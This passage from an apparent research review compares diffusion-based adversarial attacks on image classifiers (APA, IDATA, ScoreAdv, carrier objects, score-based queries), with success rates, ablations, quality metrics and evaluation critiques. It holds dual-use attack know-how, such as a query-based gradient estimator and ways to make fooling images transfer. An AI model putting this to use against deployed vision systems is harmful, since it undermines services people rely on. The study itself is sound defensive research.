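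IDATA, by Pan and colleagues, reduces the memory an attack needs. It keeps two copies of the latent and updates each using the other, so every step can be reversed exactly. The attack can therefore recompute earlier states for the gradient instead of storing them all. It changes only the latent's low-frequency part, which holds broad structure rather than fine detail.

### How large is the lead over colour attacks?

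Jiang and colleagues used the ImageNet-compatible dataset, with four surrogate models and ten target models. Their success rate is the raw share of images misclassified. The table shows this rate in percent for images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, along with the average over the nine unseen models.

| Attack | MobileNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
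| Clean images | 12.1 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| ColorFool | 41.6 | 21.0 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 17.2 |
| cAdv | 44.2 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 | 32.0 |
| Semantic Adversarial Examples | 63.2 | 46.5 | 25.9 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 36.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 71.2 | 60.5 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 19.8 | 41.9 |
| ACA | 69.3 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 59.5 |
| APA-SG | 89.0 | 90.1 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 45.7 | 75.3 |
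| APA-GC | 97.6 | 98.4 | 93.5 | 75.6 | 63.8 | 88.0 |

APA-GC leads Natural Color Fool by 46.1 points on average here, and by 36.6 to 46.7 points across the four surrogates. ACA's advantage depends much more on the target. It is no better than the filter on MobileNet-v2 and barely better on ResNet-152, but leads by 32.1 points on Swin-B. A study that tested only older convolutional networks could have concluded that ACA, a diffusion attack from 2023, was no better than the filter. This fits the earlier finding that some newer classifiers resist colour changes in particular.

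The lead also shrinks on a transformer trained to resist attacks. With an ordinary ViT-B as the surrogate, APA-GC produced 42.1% error on an adversarially trained ViT-B, compared with 35.8% for Natural Color Fool and 38.9% for Semantic Adversarial Examples. ACA did best, at 51.1%.

Huang and Tang tested ScoreAdv, a diffusion-based attack, on ten models using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category. Its average success rate on the nine unseen models was 51.2% when the adversarial images were made using ResNet-50, 50.9% using VGG-19, 49.8% using Inception-v3 and 57.3% using ViT-B. These rates were 14.3, 15.1, 14.1 and 16.5 percentage points higher than Natural Color Fool's, respectively.

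Some of that lead comes from two MLP-Mixers, networks that use neither convolution nor attention. ScoreAdv images made on VGG-19 fooled them 85.7% and 75.0% of the time, but fooled each of the other unseen models at most 49.1% of the time. Without the Mixers, the lead for images made on VGG-19 falls from 15.1 to 10.1 points.

The main results do not include the models' error rates on unmodified images or define success. ScoreAdv is a targeted attack, but the rates probably count any wrong label as a success. Even PGD, a simple pixel attack, scores 41.4% from ResNet-50 to one of the Mixers. That rate would be extraordinary if only the chosen label counted, because targeted noise from a single network rarely transferred in earlier tests.

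Pan and colleagues tested 11 target models on the ImageNet-compatible dataset, where the models' clean error averaged 10.6%. Their colour baselines were cAdv and ReColorAdv, but they did not include Natural Color Fool. The next table gives average raw error rates, in percent, on the ten models other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | ReColorAdv | cAdv | IDATA | IDATA's lead over the better colour attack |
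|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 40.9 | 62.7 | 21.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 13.0 |
| Swin-B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 19.0 |
| Mixer-B | 31.3 | 27.3 | 56.6 | 25.3 |

The averages in the Inception-v3 row differ from the published ones. The paper reports 43.0% for IDATA, but that average includes Inception-v3, the surrogate, which the column is supposed to exclude.

Inception-v3 mislabels 19.5% of the clean images in this test but only 4.8% in APA's test on the same dataset. The results of Yuan and colleagues and the AdvCF paper differ in a similar way. Pan and colleagues resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which supports the earlier suspicion that small images cause the extra mistakes.

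DiffAttack succeeds on 75.6% of images when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 in the IDATA paper, but on 51.2% in the ScoreAdv paper. Differences like this are one reason not to rank APA, ScoreAdv and IDATA by their published rates.

### Is the diffusion model responsible for the lead?

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of APA and measured transfer from ResNet-50:

| Version of APA | Error on unseen models, % |
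|---|---|
| Latent attack only | 48.3 |
| With steering of individual steps | 54.9 |
| With averaged, varied gradients | 62.4 |
| With both (APA-SG) | 75.3 |
| With both and the full gradient (APA-GC) | 88.0 |

The simplest version of APA beats Natural Color Fool by only 6.4 points, so most of APA's final lead comes from better ways of computing and using the gradient. Random resizing and padding helped attacks based on pixel noise long before APA, and an attacker could also average a colour filter's gradient over varied copies of an image. The paper does not test Natural Color Fool with that addition, which would be a fairer comparison.

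The simplest version also transfers less well than ACA, which scores 59.5%. This is probably because the LoRA keeps the image closer to the original. In tests of a one-stage version of APA, a stronger similarity term raised SSIM and lowered attack success, so APA also has a trade-off between naturalness and transfer.

IDATA shows the same trade-off. In its ablation, adding a low-frequency restriction to the memory-saving version lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, although Pan and colleagues say the restriction improves transfer. The restriction also lowered LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, so the images look closer to the originals.

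The comparisons with norm-bounded attacks are less informative. The IDATA paper uses DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, which predate MEF and OPS, the strong pixel attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A lead over colour filters does not show that diffusion attacks also beat the best pixel attacks.

### Does the picture still show the same object?

Encoding and rebuilding a photograph could cause some errors even without an attack. Jiang and colleagues measured this for APA by running only the tuned diffusion model. Error rose from 6.8% on clean images to 7.6% on rebuilt ones, so rebuilding added only 0.8 points. The rebuilt images had an SSIM of 0.85, so quality scores for a diffusion attack include some change that comes from rebuilding the image.

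A small reconstruction error does not rule out damage from perturbing the latent. Jiang and colleagues show examples in which modest random noise in an untuned model's latent changes the image's content. A useful control would add random noise as large as the attack's perturbation and count the classifiers' mistakes. Random recolouring was a similar control for Natural Color Fool, and it showed how much of that attack's transfer needed no surrogate. The published tables do not include the random-noise control.

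APA's quality scores can at least be compared with the filter's. The scores are for images made on ResNet-50. APA-GC-P is a version of APA that changes the text prompt's embedding instead of the latent.

| Attack | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM | NIMA | Error on unseen models, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 0.40 | 0.83 | 4.97 | 41.9 |
| ACA | 0.37 | 0.61 | 5.38 | 59.5 |
| APA-GC | 0.23 | 0.69 | 5.39 | 88.0 |
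| APA-GC-P | 0.09 | 0.82 | 5.22 | 62.1 |

APA-GC-P is the most convincing evidence for diffusion attacks. It beats Natural Color Fool by 20.2 points while matching it on SSIM and staying far closer to the original on LPIPS. APA-GC has a larger lead but a lower SSIM, which is consistent with an attack that alters structure as well as colour. Both versions have higher NIMA scores than the clean photographs, which average 4.99. Diffusion models tend to produce attractive pictures, so a high score does not show that the object was preserved.

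ScoreAdv also scores better than Natural Color Fool, with an LPIPS of 0.124 against 0.355 and an FID of 44.9 against 70.9. Its PSNR of 30.8 corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 7 levels out of 255, compared with about 45 for Natural Color Fool. An attack that redrew much of the scene from noise would be unlikely to stay this close to the original, so most of the finished image probably comes from the reference photograph.

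For examples generated on ResNet-50, IDATA has an LPIPS of 0.133, slightly better than the two colour attacks' 0.154 and 0.156. However, IDATA minimises LPIPS during the attack, which partly accounts for its good score. Its FID is 59.8, compared with 63.4 for ReColorAdv and 65.7 for cAdv.

The main experiments in all three papers use automatic measures, not human judgments of what the pictures show. IDATA's prompt names the true class and ScoreAdv steers towards it, which helps somewhat to preserve the object, but neither method guarantees that the true class is still the correct label.

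Bad labels could cancel these leads. If people reject a share $r$ of an attack's images, its valid success rate is at least the raw rate minus $r$. To cancel APA-GC's 46.1-point lead from ResNet-50, people would have to reject at least 46.1% of its images, even if they accepted every image from Natural Color Fool. Rejecting about 14% could cancel ScoreAdv's lead from Inception-v3, and 13% could cancel IDATA's. Rejection rates of that size are plausible, since voters in the 2018 test by Song and colleagues did not confirm the labels of 11% to 13% of the synthetic digits.

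### Adding a second object

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, try to protect the main subject of an image by adding a "carrier", a less prominent object in the background, for the attack to act on instead. They then steer an image generator called FLUX towards a chosen wrong label. To make a classifier label a picture of a backpack as "zebra", for example, they might add a brown horse or an actual zebra.

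The attack scales its whole gradient to a fixed size before using it. Let $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ be the parts of the gradient for the subject, the carrier and the rest of the image. The subject's share of the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\|g_S\|_2}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|_2^2 + \|g_C\|_2^2 + \|g_R\|_2^2}}.$$

If the subject's part has length 3 and the rest has length 4, this is 0.6. Adding a carrier with a part of length 12 lowers it to about 0.23 if the other two parts stay the same, which they may not in a new picture. In a test with strong guidance, though, the subject stayed closer to its original appearance with a carrier. Its similarity score (1 means identical) was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 or 0.98 with one, depending on the method.

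The experiment paired 20 subjects with 30 target labels and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On unseen models, the attack succeeded if the target label was among the classifier's five highest-scoring labels. All rates below are percentages on this measure. The published averages are consistent with testing five unseen models on 600 images each.

| Method and carrier | ResNet-50 before the attack | ResNet-50 after the attack | Unseen models after the attack |
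|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | – | 98.0 | 2.2 |
| Pasted scene, different object | 1.8 | 99.5 | 7.2 |
| Pasted scene, target object | 25.0 | 99.7 | 34.2 |
| Painted in first, different object | 1.2 | 98.5 | 3.0 |
| Painted in first, target object | 46.3 | 99.8 | 52.1 |
| Painted in during the attack, different object | 1.0 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| Painted in during the attack, target object | 46.7 | 90.7 | 55.1 |

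Adding the target object seems to make a chosen label transfer about half the time, but much of this may come from the object itself rather than the attack. ResNet-50 already listed the target label for 46.3% of the unattacked pictures with a painted-in target object. If the unseen models did the same, the attack raised the rate by only about 6 points, to 52.1%. The same estimate gives about 9 points for pasted scenes and 8 for objects painted in during the attack.

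To remove this effect on the surrogate, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also calculate success only for pictures where ResNet-50 did not list the label beforehand. With the target object, this conditional rate is 99.6% for pasted scenes, 99.7% for objects painted in first and 82.5% for objects painted in during the attack. These rates show that the guidance works on ResNet-50, but they do not measure transfer to other models.

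Listing "zebra" among five labels is also reasonable when the picture contains a zebra, and the classifier may still correctly rank the backpack first. The rows with a different object are closer to a real test of targeted transfer, and their rates are 3.0% to 7.2%.

Unlike the three papers above, this one includes a human check. Three people per image chose the main subject from four labels, and the majority picked the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images. This is strong evidence that the subject stayed recognisable and dominant. The participants were not asked whether the target object was also visible, so their answers cannot establish that the classifier was wrong to list it.

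### The cost of a diffusion attack

A diffusion attack has to run a large image generator many times for every photograph. APA-SG runs ten rounds of 50 denoising steps, which takes about 500 noise predictions if each step needs one, and it also trains a new LoRA for each image. IDATA runs 20 rounds of 20 steps with two predictions per step, or about 800 predictions, and must recompute states to get its gradient. ScoreAdv runs three rounds of 1,000 steps with two predictions per step, or about 6,000 predictions.

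Filter attacks such as ACE and Natural Color Fool run no image generator, and ACE took only about two seconds per image.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In the IDATA ablation, storing every state used 37.9 GB of peak graphics memory, while the reversible version used 13.1 GB with almost the same success rate, so the attack can run on much cheaper hardware. The time and memory it still needs may not matter to an attacker who wants one good image, but they will matter to a researcher who wants to test thousands of images on many surrogates.

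### What access to the target's scores adds

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, replace the surrogate with queries to the target. The attacker sees the target's output probabilities but not its gradient. One version estimates the gradient by nudging the latent $x$ in random directions $u_k$ and comparing the results:

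$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_k) - S(x-\eta u_k)\big]\,u_k.$$

Here $S$ is the logarithm of the target's probability for the leading wrong class, $\eta$ is the size of the nudge and $q$ is the number of directions. If a nudge in one direction raises $S$ and the opposite nudge lowers it, the estimate points in the first direction. The attack updates the latent after each denoising step.

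With 720 queries per image, this attack reduced average accuracy across 11 target models to 12.1%. APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack in the comparison, reduced it to 17.7%, which is 5.6 points higher. The query-based attack's images were also statistically closer to the clean set, with an FID of 59.6 against 72.0 for APA-GC.

The gain is much smaller than the 35-to-41-point gap between direct search and transfer in Adversarial Scenario Attack. Much of this difference may come from when the attacks stop, since Adversarial Scenario Attack ends at its first success and APA-GC keeps raising the surrogate's loss for all ten rounds. A transfer attacker can apparently make up for much of the missing feedback from the target model by raising the surrogate's loss further, though this makes the image look less natural.

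Chen and colleagues (2026) also guide the diffusion model with the target's second-ranked class. If the target ranks "cat" just below "dog", the diffusion model steers the image slightly towards a cat. This needs one more query per step and lowered average accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points across six query methods. It can also add cat features, which again risks changing the true label. A gentler variant searches for a small change to the original prompt's representation. With 60 queries per step for the latent, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7, but the search itself needs extra queries.

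On ResNet-50, the attack that used probabilities beat one that saw only the predicted label, even when the label-only attack had ten times as many queries. A company could therefore remove much of this advantage by returning only labels, but that would not stop a transfer attack.
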